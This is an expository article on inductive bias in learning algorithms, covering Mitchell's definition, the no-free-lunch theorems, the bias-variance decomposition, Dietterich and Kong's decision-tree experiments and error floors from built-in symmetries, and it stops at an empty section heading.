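# Inductive bias in learning algorithms, and when more data can overcome a wrong assumption

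## What an inductive bias is and why every learner has one

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to choose one rule over another when both fit the examples it has seen. Every algorithm that makes predictions about new cases has one. An engineer may build it in on purpose, for instance by requiring the rule to be a straight line, or it may be a by-product of how the algorithm searches for a rule. An algorithm whose bias suits the problem can learn from few examples. Otherwise it may need far more, and in some cases no amount of data will help. When a trained system makes mistakes, the person training it therefore has to decide whether to collect more data or change the assumption.

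### Learning from examples

A learning algorithm, or learner, starts with training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each or emails marked as spam or not spam. From these it produces a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs that aren't among the examples. The target is the rule that actually connects inputs to outputs, and the learner's hypothesis class is the set of all rules it can produce. Training error is the share of the training examples that the chosen rule gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Test error is the one that matters, because a program can get zero training error just by storing the training examples.

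Two rules can fit the same examples but give different answers for new ones. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe a learner that must work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. Stability depends only on shape, but the learner isn't told this. Its examples are a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour might output the rule that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that can describe blocks only by shape would output the rule that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules have zero training error, but they give opposite answers for a small blue sphere, and nothing in the two examples favours either answer.

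Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of this kind of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. The definition is broad enough to cover both the language in which a learner can state its rules and the order in which it tries them.

A textbook chapter of 1997 contains a sharper version, Mitchell's *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. A learner's prediction about a new case does not follow logically from its examples, so Mitchell asks what one would have to add to the examples to make it follow. Write L(x, D) for the label that learner L gives to a new input x after training on examples D. A set of assertions B is then an inductive bias of L if it contains nothing superfluous and if, whatever the target, the examples D of it and the new input x,

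(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D)

where ∧ means "and" and ⊢ means "entails by deduction". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, illustrates the definition with swans. A program sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white. The prediction becomes a deduction once someone adds the premise that all swans are the same colour.

Mitchell uses this definition to rank learners by how much they assume. A rote learner stores its examples and declines to answer about anything else, so its B is empty. The candidate-elimination algorithm keeps every rule in its class that fits the examples and answers only when all of them agree. Its only assumption is that the class contains the target. Find-S, which outputs the most specific rule that fits, also assumes that every case is a "no" unless its other knowledge entails a "yes". A learner that assumes more will answer more new cases, but its answers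 are only as reliable as its assumptions. Nobody can write out B in full for a neural network, so the 1980 wording is usually more useful for modern systems.

### A learner with no assumptions

Mitchell argues that a learner needs assumptions, and a small example helps explain why. Five yes/no features give 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. A concept is a choice of which inputs get the label "yes", so there are 2³² concepts, about 4.3 billion. A learner restricted to conjunctions, which are rules of the form "feature 1 is yes and feature 4 is no", can choose among 3⁵ = 243 rules, because each feature must be yes, must be no, or does not matter. It can express about one concept in 18 million.

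In the textbook's larger example, the task is to predict, from six attributes of the weather, the days on which Aldo enjoys a water sport. There are 96 possible days and so 2⁹⁶ possible concepts, and conjunctions can express only 973 of them. "Sunny or cloudy" is not one of the 973. If three days differ only in that one is sunny, one is cloudy and one is rainy, and Aldo enjoys the sport on all but the rainy day, no conjunction fits all three examples.

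Enlarging the class until it contains every possible rule guarantees that it contains the target, but the learner can then no longer generalise. For any unseen input x, each rule that fits the training examples and labels x "yes" has a counterpart that labels x "no" and agrees with it on every other input. The counterpart is in the class because the class contains every rule, and it fits the training examples because x is not one of them. So exactly half of the rules that fit the training examples label x "yes".

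With five yes/no features, a learner that allows every possible rule and has seen 20 of the 32 inputs still has 2¹² = 4,096 rules that fit its data. For any unseen input, half of these rules give one label and half give the other. After 31 inputs, two rules remain, and they give opposite labels to the last input. More data never helps this learner classify an input it has not yet seen. It is a lookup table, and Mitchell concludes that such a learner has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

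Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, extend the count to any number of outputs. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the examples, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output at any unseen input. In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, on the rule that the output equals the input. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three examples just as well and sends 0 to 9.

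The small number of straight-line rules does not by itself single out the line. There are only 19² = 361 of them, and a rule from a small class is less likely to fit by luck, but there are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the awkward cubic. People who guess 0 preferred straight lines before they saw the data.

Experience cannot supply the first such preference, because the same count applies one level up. If each past problem is an example and the next problem is the unseen input, the past problems leave every possible next rule equally open. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a vast population carries one rule, drawn evenly from all the possible ones, and each day the creatures that give the wrong output for that day's number die. After three days every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11, but on the fourth day the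 survival rate is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some rules were already more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues suppose this was true of the first living things, since chemistry produces simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones.

### Hard and soft assumptions

The flipping argument gives all the surviving rules equal weight. A learner can depart from this in two ways. A hard assumption, such as the restriction to conjunctions, removes rules from the hypothesis class, and no data can bring them back. A soft assumption ranks some rules below others but keeps them all available, so enough data can still lead the learner to a rule it first ranked low.

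Decision trees are the standard example of a soft assumption. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, and ID3, an early algorithm for growing one, has a hypothesis class that contains every concept. In his lecture slides, Mitchell (1997) says ID3 is still "not really" unbiased, because it prefers short trees with the most informative questions near the root. The course notes *Decision Tree Learning* call this kind of assumption "preference bias" and the hard kind "restriction bias". A learner can have both. For example, Riddle (1998) describes a program that can output only linear functions, which is a hard assumption, and whose method of tuning the weights makes it prefer some of those functions over others.

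| Learner | What it rules out (hard) | What it favours (soft) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Any rule whose output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | Often small weights, depending on the tuning method |
| Decision tree | Nothing, over yes/no features, if the tree may grow freely | Short trees |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the closest training examples | Very little | Rules that give nearby inputs the same label |
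| Convolutional network, a network for images | Rules that treat the same pattern differently in different parts of the image | Whatever its training procedure favours |
| Large network that learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce training error | Little that matters in practice | Simple rules, on the leading account |

A convolutional network has a hard assumption built into its design. As Wilson explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), one starts with a network in which every unit connects to every input, deletes most of the connections, and forces many of the rest to share the same values. Each unit then responds only to a small patch of the image, and when the image shifts, the units' responses shift to match.

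Wilson illustrates a soft assumption with polynomials. The learner fits a polynomial with powers of x up to some high limit by minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the training points lie on a straight line, the learner outputs that line, even though many wiggly curves in its class also pass through the points. If the points lie on a curve, it uses higher powers despite the penalty.

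The inductive bias of large networks seems to depend less on the limits of what they can represent than on soft constraints within those limits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, makes this claim and adds that this surprised even specialists in learning theory.

### The same data under different priors

A Bayesian learner expresses its assumptions as probabilities. It starts with a prior, which gives each rule a probability before the learner sees any data. It then multiplies each rule's prior probability by the probability that the rule gave to the data, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A rule with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data, so a zero prior is a hard assumption. A rule with a small prior can still reach a high posterior if it gives the data a much higher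 probability than the other rules do.

Yudkowsky uses an urn of ten balls, each red or white, to show how much depends on the prior. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. The chance that the fourth is red depends on what the learner assumed about the urn's contents before the first draw.

| What the learner assumes about the urn | Chance that the next ball is red |
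|---|---|
| It holds exactly five red and five white balls | 2/7 |
| Someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and gave each ball that chance of being red | 4/5 |
| A monkey filled it, and each ball independently had a 1/4 chance of being red | 1/4 |

Under the five-and-five assumption, drawing three reds in a row leaves two red balls among seven, and each red ball drawn makes red less likely on the next draw. Under the random-number assumption, three reds in a row are evidence that the number of red balls was high, so each red ball drawn makes red more likely on the next draw. Before any draw, both assumptions give every ball a one-half chance of being red. A learner's inductive bias therefore depends on the probabilities it assigns to whole sequences, and cannot be determined from its initial probabilities for single draws.

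The learner with the monkey prior never changes its estimate. It starts at 1/4, is still at 1/4 after three reds, and would be after nine, because under this prior one ball gives no information about another. Yudkowsky describes such learners as having a "maximum-entropy" prior, meaning one with no structure at all. A commenter on a later rerun of the essay fairly objected that the monkey's prior does not strictly fit that description, since the maximum-entropy prior over sequences of draws is a fair coin, with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. Learning fails under both priors because the draws are independent.

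Another reader asked about the ordinary situation in which nobody knows how the balls got into the urn. One can give each of the three stories a probability of one third, Yudkowsky replied, and the mixture is simply another prior, which needs only slightly more evidence to learn which story is true. Working it through, the three red balls raise the random-number story to about 72 per cent and cut the monkey to about 4 per cent, and the mixture puts the chance of a fourth red at roughly 65 per cent. The learner can now recover from a wrong first guess, but only among the stories that someone included. (None of this concerns statistical bias, a systematic error in a learner's predictions, which shares little with inductive bias except the word.)

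### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's argument is about a learner with no assumptions. The physicist David Wolpert proved a result about all learners that sounds more drastic. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small version. Someone predicts each morning for three days whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, so there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records so far, so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. For any one method, each of the eight histories produces a different pattern of hits and misses. The method is therefore right every time in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the last. If the eight histories are weighted equally, every method has an average error of one half.

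The general theorem has the same form. For any algorithm that learns yes/no labels from fewer training examples than there are possible inputs, the error rate on inputs outside the training set is one half when averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labeling the inputs. Wolpert states in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that for any two algorithms there are "as many" targets on which the first has the lower expected error as there are targets on which the second does.

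This holds even for cross-validation, the common practice of testing several candidate algorithms on a set-aside part of the training data and keeping the best. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst, does equally well on the uniform average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that averaging uniformly over all labellings amounts to assuming that the label of every unseen input is a coin flip. No method can learn anything under that assumption, so all methods tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept it and think Wolpert has the burden of defending it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and does not recommend believing in it. On his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. He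 adds that observing that the real world is not uniform does not help us choose an algorithm. This holds even if the critics are right about the uniform average, since a non-uniform world could favour anti-cross-validation as easily as cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker claim that does not rely on averaging. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. They argue that this does not undermine the standard methods, which take a hypothesis class as input as well as data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, outputs the rule with the lowest training error in a class that somebody supplies. Learning theory guarantees that, for a suitably limited class and enough examples, this rule will probably be nearly as good as the best rule in the class. That justifies minimising training error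 rather than maximising it, but it does not guarantee that the class contains a good rule.

Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type hold the target fixed and average over possible training sets, although in practice one knows the training set and not the target. He adds that they usually count inputs the learner has already seen. Turning them into a statement about unseen inputs, given the data in hand, requires an assumption about which targets are likely. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee free of assumptions, but much less of one for Sterkenburg and Grünwald, because the methods they defend openly take an assumption, the hypothesis class, as one of their two inputs. Replacing a fixed class with a weighted one does not change this, because *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that methods which penalise complicated rules also depend on a restrictive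 choice made beforehand, and have guarantees only relative to it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a different reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that real problems look nothing like draws from a uniform distribution. They compare the two using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all random strings are incompressible. The chance that one has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself is below one in a million.

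Real labels can be compressed. Researchers trained networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small photographs, then used each network's predictions to encode the correct labels, counting the size of the compressed network as part of the message. For most of the datasets, the message was much shorter than a direct list of the labels, so we can reject with extremely high confidence the idea that those labels were uniformly random.

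Goldblum and colleagues also found that the learners share this bias towards simplicity. Convolutional networks did well on tables about advertising clicks and airline delays rearranged as images, though such tables have no spatial structure for a convolution to exploit. Language models assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained models with random weights did so. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner biased towards simple rules can serve many fields, and that the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to hand-build a learner for each.

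The evidence supports that conclusion for the kinds of data people collect, which are probably those in which they expected to find a pattern. A preference for short descriptions is itself a bias, so the evidence does not show that the learner has none. Simplicity is not a neutral standard either. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the length of a description depends on the language, and any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some suitably chosen code. They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner can already access. Their ideal is a version of Solomonoff induction, a method that weights every possible program by its length and that no computer can carry out in full, and they cite evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical that this ideal explains why deep networks succeed, on the ground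 that every method a computer can run, deep networks included, has restrictive assumptions of its own.

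## Telling a wrong assumption apart from statistical bias and underfitting

A learner's built-in assumption is wrong for a problem if it rules out the target or ranks it too low. Statistical bias is an average error in the learner's predictions, and underfitting is a failure to fit the training examples. People tend to use either term when a trained system keeps making the same kind of mistake, which can sound like a judgment of the assumption. But a learner can be statistically biased with a suitable assumption, and it can fit its training examples perfectly with a wrong one.

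### Statistical bias, variance and noise

Suppose someone trains the same learner many times, each time on a fresh set of n examples from the same source. The learned rules will differ, because the examples do. Let f(x) be the target's output for an input x, let h(x) be the learner's prediction after one of these training runs, and let h̄(x) be the average prediction over all possible training sets of size n. Then

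bias(x) = h̄(x) − f(x)

variance(x) = E[(h(x) − h̄(x))²]

where E means the average over training sets. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one training set to the next, and variance measures the part that changes.

Observed outcomes usually contain noise as well, so that y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random with average zero and variance σ². The expected squared error on a new outcome is then

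E[(y − h(x))²] = bias(x)² + variance(x) + σ²

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves this by adding and subtracting the average prediction h̄(x). The error y − h(x) is then the sum of the noise ε, f(x) − h̄(x) and h̄(x) − h(x). Squaring that sum gives the three terms of the formula plus cross terms, which average to zero because the noise is independent of the training set and h(x) equals h̄(x) on average.

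This formula applies to squared error. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that no single three-part formula covers classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, extends the squared-error formula to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the one most often used to train classifiers and language models.

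Statistical bias depends on the learner, the target and the sample size. A program that fits straight lines has no statistical bias if the target is a line and a lot if the target is a parabola, though its inductive bias is the same in both cases. The psychologist Griffiths distinguishes the two terms for this reason in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*.

Griffiths also ran a small simulation with a quadratic target. He generated 100 training sets of 10 noisy points each and fitted a line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to each set. The lines were fairly alike, but their average was far from the target. The eighth-degree curves averaged out close to the target but varied wildly from one another. The quadratics were similar to one another and averaged out close to the target. When he repeated the simulation with 100 points per set, the eighth-degree curves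 varied hardly more than the quadratics. Ten times the data had removed most of the extra variability caused by too flexible a class, but no amount of data would let a straight line match a quadratic.

A richer hypothesis class tends to lower bias and raise variance, which textbooks often present as a trade-off, but there are exceptions. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found that both can fall together as a neural network gets wider. One therefore has to measure variance rather than infer it from the size of the model.

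### Underfitting

A learner underfits when it fails to fit even its training examples as well as it should, given the noise in their labels. If 5 per cent of the training labels are wrong, a rule with 5 per cent training error may be exactly right, and a rule with less has probably begun to memorise the wrong labels. Unlike statistical bias, underfitting is visible from a single training run. According to 1cademy's *Underfitting*, a study note on a deep learning textbook, the usual symptom is that training error and validation error (the error on examples set aside during training) are both substantial and close together.

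*Mathematics of Data Science* distinguishes two causes of underfitting. The learner's class of rules may contain none that fits. This is a flaw in the learner's design, and infinite data would not fix it. Or the class may contain a good rule that the fitting procedure fails to reach, for example because of a heavy penalty on large weights or because training stopped too early.

### Three cases

Suppose a learner uses least squares, which minimises the total squared error, to fit a line to the target y = x², with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. With plenty of data, the fit approaches the flat line y = 1/3, which is too high by 1/3 in the middle and too low by 2/3 at the ends. This learner underfits, has large statistical bias, and has a hypothesis class that does not contain the target. More examples only bring the fit closer to the same flat line.

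A decision tree can sort points in a plane into two classes by asking questions such as "is the first coordinate above 7?" Each question splits the plane along a vertical or horizontal line, so the tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. If the tree grows until every leaf holds examples of only one class, and the labels are free of noise, it will classify all its training examples correctly. The tree then does not underfit, but its assumption that the boundary is made of vertical and horizontal pieces is still wrong, and it will misclassify new points that fall between the staircase and the slanted line.

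Ridge regression gives the opposite case. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the target is y = 2x and the squares of the training inputs add up to 10. Ridge then multiplies the least-squares slope by 10/(10 + λ). With λ = 10, the average slope is 1 when it should be 2, so the learner underfits and is badly biased even though it can represent the target. With a hundred times as many similar examples and the same λ, the factor becomes 1,000/1,010 and the average slope 1.98, so the statistical bias nearly vanishes.

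A little of this bias can reduce error. In the same example with the original data, λ = 1 gives an average slope of 1.82, and the expected squared error of the slope is about 0.36. That error is 1.1 for λ = 10 and 0.40 for ordinary least squares, which has no bias. The mild penalty of λ = 1 lowers the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. So statistical bias in a learner doesn't prove that its assumption is bad.

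### Dietterich and Kong's experiments

Dietterich and Kong (1995) made the classic attempt to connect these ideas in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. They proposed measuring a learner's statistical bias and variance to diagnose faults in its inductive bias. They call a hard assumption appropriate if the hypothesis class contains good approximations to the target. A soft assumption is too strong if it leads the learner to poorer rules when better ones are available, and too weak if it leaves the learner too many rules to choose from. They expected the following pattern.

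| Hard assumption | Soft assumption | Statistical bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Too strong | High | Low |
| Appropriate | About right | Low | Low |
| Appropriate | Too weak | Low | High |
| Inappropriate | Too strong | High | Low |
| Inappropriate | About right | High | Moderate |
| Inappropriate | Too weak | High | High |

A learner with an excessive preference has high bias and low variance whether its class is right or wrong. Someone deciding whether to collect more data most needs to know if the class is right, but measurements at one training-set size do not reveal this.

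*How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) gives a toy model that helps explain why a wrong assumption can raise the variance as well as the statistical bias. A learner has to guess a yes/no value. With probability s it gives a built-in answer, and otherwise it copies a training label, which noise has flipped with probability p. The guess is wrong with probability (1 − s)p if the built-in answer is right, and s + (1 − s)p if it is wrong. At s = 1, a wrong assumption produces the largest possible statistical bias and no variance, because the learner gives the same wrong answer every time. At s = 0.5, without noise, a learner with a wrong assumption is right only when it copies the label, which is half the time, so its variance is 1/4. With a right assumption, the variance is zero.

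Dietterich and Kong tested their scheme on artificial problems with targets they had chosen. The inputs were points in a square with sides of length 15. For each problem, they drew 200 training sets of 200 examples and trained C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, on each. They tested all 200 trees on a grid of 22,801 points and counted a point as a bias error if more than half of the trees got it wrong. They defined the variance as the average number of errors per tree minus the number of bias errors.

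C4.5's assumption that class boundaries run parallel to the axes was equally wrong on two problems with sloped boundaries, but its statistical bias was lower on the second. On the first, a two-class problem with one sloped boundary, the average tree made 536 errors, 297 from bias and 239 from variance. The bias errors lay where C4.5 approximated the slope with vertical cuts. The second problem had a boundary with a slope of exactly 1. The average tree made more errors, 821, but only 177 came from bias, because vertical and horizontal cuts were equally likely and the trees' different staircase-shaped boundaries cancelled out in the vote.

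Low statistical bias does not prove that the hypothesis class contains the target. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, explain that the average of many rules need not belong to the class. If each rule is a single step, the average of two rules with steps in different places has two steps, so it is outside the class. The average can therefore be closer to the target than the best single rule is. In one of their experiments, the statistical bias of a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a category, fell to zero once the tree was more than six questions deep, although even the best tree of that size still had some error. They show that statistical bias is the error floor (the error of the best rule in the class, beyond noise) plus a second term that can be negative. The second term is zero for ordinary least squares, which may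 be why so many texts treat statistical bias and the error floor as the same quantity.

Dietterich and Kong's main test was a problem with six classes and no axis-parallel boundaries.

| Learner | Average errors | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5, with unreliable branches pruned | 2,942 | 1,927 | 1,015 |
| C4.5, at least 25 examples per leaf | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
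| Vote of 200 C4.5 trees, each grown on a random resample of the data | 2,648 | 2,067 | 581 |
| Vote of 200 C4.5 trees with randomised questions | 2,627 | 1,772 | 855 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |

Requiring 25 examples per leaf limits a tree to eight regions, since there are only 200 examples. The trees became stable but very inaccurate, as expected under the scheme when an assumption is too strong. Nearest neighbour had little bias because it can draw a boundary of any shape, but a lot of variance because moving one training example shifts the boundary nearby. It still made the fewest errors of the six. In a last problem, whose boundaries an axis-parallel tree can represent exactly, the average C4.5 tree made 17 errors, all from variance.

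They also varied the size of the training set on the six-class problem. C4.5's statistical bias fell as the sample grew, because it grows larger trees on larger samples, and larger trees make finer staircases. Its variance stayed large because it still had very many trees to choose among. Nearest neighbour's bias approached zero, and its variance also fell, but more slowly.

Dietterich and Kong label C4.5's assumption on this problem "inappropriate and too weak", but "inappropriate" fits their own definition badly. A big enough tree can approximate a slanted boundary arbitrarily closely, so the class does contain good approximations, though they are large and take many examples to find. The bias falls as one would expect if the class is adequate and the preference for small trees weakens as data accumulate. Even the 25-example rule loosens with more data, since a training set of 2,000 would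 allow 80 regions, while a fixed limit of eight leaves would not change.

Their way of counting also has problems. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, objects that it ignores noise and allows negative variance. If 120 of the 200 trees misclassify a point, that point adds 1 to the bias but only 0.6 to the average error, so it adds −0.4 to the variance. Domingos keeps variance positive and subtracts it from the error at such points, because a learner that is usually wrong there gains from being inconsistent. The 1,046 variance errors are therefore a net figure, the extra mistakes at points the majority gets right minus the correct predictions at points it gets wrong. The comparison between learners still holds, but the two columns don't count separate sets of mistakes.

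Dietterich and Kong concluded that variance is an important cause of poor performance in decision trees, more so than an unsuitable assumption. Voting over 200 resampled trees lowered the error on all five real datasets they tried. On NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English words from their spelling, the error fell from 30 to about 27 per cent. At least some of the original error was therefore not due to the axis-parallel assumption.

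### What to measure, and in what order

The first step is to compare the training error, which is available without extra work, with the noise level. If the error is well above that level, the learner underfits. The next step is to loosen whatever might be restricting the learner, by reducing the penalty, allowing a deeper tree or training for longer, and fit again.

If the training error is low and the test error is not, you can train the learner on several different training sets of the same size and compare its predictions on the same test inputs. The variance is the spread of these predictions, and the statistical bias is the difference between their average, or majority vote, and the target. You can repeat this at other sizes without new examples by drawing smaller training sets from the existing data.

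| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| High training error that falls when the constraint is loosened | The constraint was too strong for this much data, and the class may be fine |
| High training error whatever the settings | The class probably lacks a good rule, or the training method can't find it; more data will not help |
| Low training error, low bias, high variance | The assumption is too weak for this much data; more data or voting should help |
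| Low training error, high bias that falls as the training sets grow | A soft assumption disfavours the target, and more data is overcoming it |
| Low training error, high bias that stays level as the training sets grow | Suspect a hard assumption, and estimate the error floor |

These conclusions are weaker for deep networks. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* that, in ensembles of deep classifiers, squared bias roughly equals variance at each point the ensemble classifies correctly. Comparing the two is therefore little help in judging the assumption, and the training error and the trend with more data deserve more weight.

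Variance can be measured without knowing the right answers, because it depends only on how the learner's predictions differ from one another. Statistical bias is the distance from the target, so measuring it requires knowing the target. Dietterich and Kong knew it because they had invented their problems. On real data, held-out labels usually stand in for the target. *Learning ON Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees* (2025) sets half of the data aside for testing. For each size tested, between 200 and 2,500 examples, it draws 50 training sets from the other half. Both bias and variance fell as the training sets grew. However, training sets drawn from one pool overlap, and Baygin and colleagues warn that repeated splits of one dataset do not capture the variation between fresh datasets, so the measured variance is likely too low.

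Held-out labels also contain noise, and this method counts the noise as bias. If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a learner that has found the target exactly will appear to have a bias of 5 per cent. Practitioners correct for this by estimating the lowest achievable error, for instance from how often careful people disagree with the labels, and subtracting it. 1cademy's *Informal and Technical Uses of Bias and Variance*, a note on a practical machine-learning guide, calls the remainder "avoidable bias" and distinguishes it from bias as statisticians define it. If the estimate is too high, some of the error caused by a wrong assumption will be mistaken for noise.

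## Checking whether the assumption rules out the right answer

If a learner's statistical bias stays level as its training set grows, a hard assumption has probably excluded the target from its hypothesis class. More data then cannot bring the learner's error below some floor above zero. One can often calculate that floor, or a lower limit on it, before collecting more data.

### Error that data can shrink and error that it cannot

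Let R(h) be the average error of a rule h on new cases, and let f be the target. Let g be the best rule in the hypothesis class and hₙ the rule that the learner picks from n examples. The excess error of hₙ, beyond unavoidable noise, is then the sum of two parts:

R(hₙ) − R(f) = [R(hₙ) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f)]

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the error floor. Learning theorists have long used this split, according to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019). The number of examples appears only in the first bracket, so more data can shrink only the estimation error. If the class contains no good solution, the learner cannot learn the task however much data it receives (Baxter, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, 2000).

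The estimation error goes to zero only if the learner would pick g with unlimited data. For learners that would pick something else, *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) separates out a third part of the error, the algorithmic error, which comes from the training method rather than the class.

### Three small cases

In the earlier example, a straight line is fitted to y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is y = 1/3, and its average squared error is the average of x⁴ minus (1/3)², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. If the labels contain no noise, least squares adds an estimation error of about 8/(35n) for large n. The excess error is therefore about 0.0912 with 100 examples and 0.0889 with 10,000, so a hundred times the data removes about 2.5 per cent of the error.

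The second learner estimates how often a coin lands heads, but considers only probabilities of 0.5 or more. The true probability is 0.3. After 1,000 flips and 300 heads, the allowed value that makes the data most probable is 0.5. It will still be 0.5 after a million flips, so the estimate stays wrong by 0.2. A Bayesian version, with a prior spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, has an average estimate of about 0.501 after the same 1,000 flips, with an uncertainty of about 0.001, so it is almost certain of a wrong value. If its prior had given the values below 0.5 a tiny probability instead of none, it would have recovered with enough flips, though a smaller probability would have required more of them.

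The third learner can only fit even functions, which give x and −x the same output. Its target is x² + 0.3x, with x again spread evenly between −1 and 1. Any function is the sum of an even part, (f(x) + f(−x))/2, and an odd part, (f(x) − f(−x))/2. For this target, those parts are x² and 0.3x. Their product averages to zero over these inputs, so the best even model reproduces x² and misses 0.3x. Its error floor is the average of (0.3x)², which is 0.09/3 = 0.03. The floor would be the same for an even neural network of any size, because no even function comes closer to the target.

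### The floor under a wrong symmetry

Evenness is a simple example of a built-in symmetry. A learner is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if the output transforms in the same way, as when shifting a photograph shifts the learner's outline of a cat. An orbit is the set of all inputs that the symmetry turns into one another, such as x and −x, or the four versions of an image produced by quarter turns.

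The split into even and odd parts carries over to other symmetries. According to *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021), averaging over orbits divides any function into a symmetric part and a remainder at right angles to it. Chen (2026), in *Symmetry Discovery in Quantum Learning*, uses this to derive the floor for squared error, when the symmetry leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The floor is the squared distance from the target to its symmetrised version, the function one gets by averaging the target over each orbit. Chen also gives a lower limit that needs only one transformation T. For an invariant learner it is

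floor ≥ ¼ × average of (f(x) − f(Tx))²

For the even model, f(x) − f(−x) is 0.6x, whose average square is 0.12. A quarter of that is 0.03, so here the limit equals the floor. Even if the target breaks only one of a learner's hundred built-in transformations, the limit is above zero.

Real inputs are seldom spread so evenly over an orbit, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require them to be. For an invariant learner predicting numbers, the error floor is the variance of the target within each orbit, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If nine in ten inputs to the even model are positive, the floor falls from 0.03 to about 0.011, because the model can fit the positive inputs closely and do badly on the rare negative ones.

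In classification, an invariant learner has to give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the label with the most probability in that orbit. The lowest error it can reach is the total probability, across all orbits, of the inputs with any other label. If an orbit consists of two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, it adds 0.3 to this minimum error.

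Wang and colleagues trained a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections on images of printed digits. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and the two digits make up a fifth of the images. By the formula, the network should get half of that fifth wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent. It got 92.5 per cent right, while an ordinary convolutional network got 96.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts a rotated 9 is not quite a 6. The calculation assumed that the two digits share all their orbits, but a network can tell them apart where their shapes differ. The calculated limit holds only if the transformed inputs really coincide.

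*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports closer agreement between the predicted ceiling and measured accuracy in an artificial task. Each example was a pair of images of three ducks, with the ducks in the second image rotated by one of eight angles. The network had to name the angle. In one version, the sign of the correct angle was reversed whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. A rotation-invariant network cannot tell left from right. It can still name 0 and 180 degrees, which are unchanged when the sign is reversed, but it can get at best half of the other six angles right. Its ceiling is therefore 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5 per cent. The trained invariant network matched this ceiling, and an unconstrained network exceeded it.

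### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

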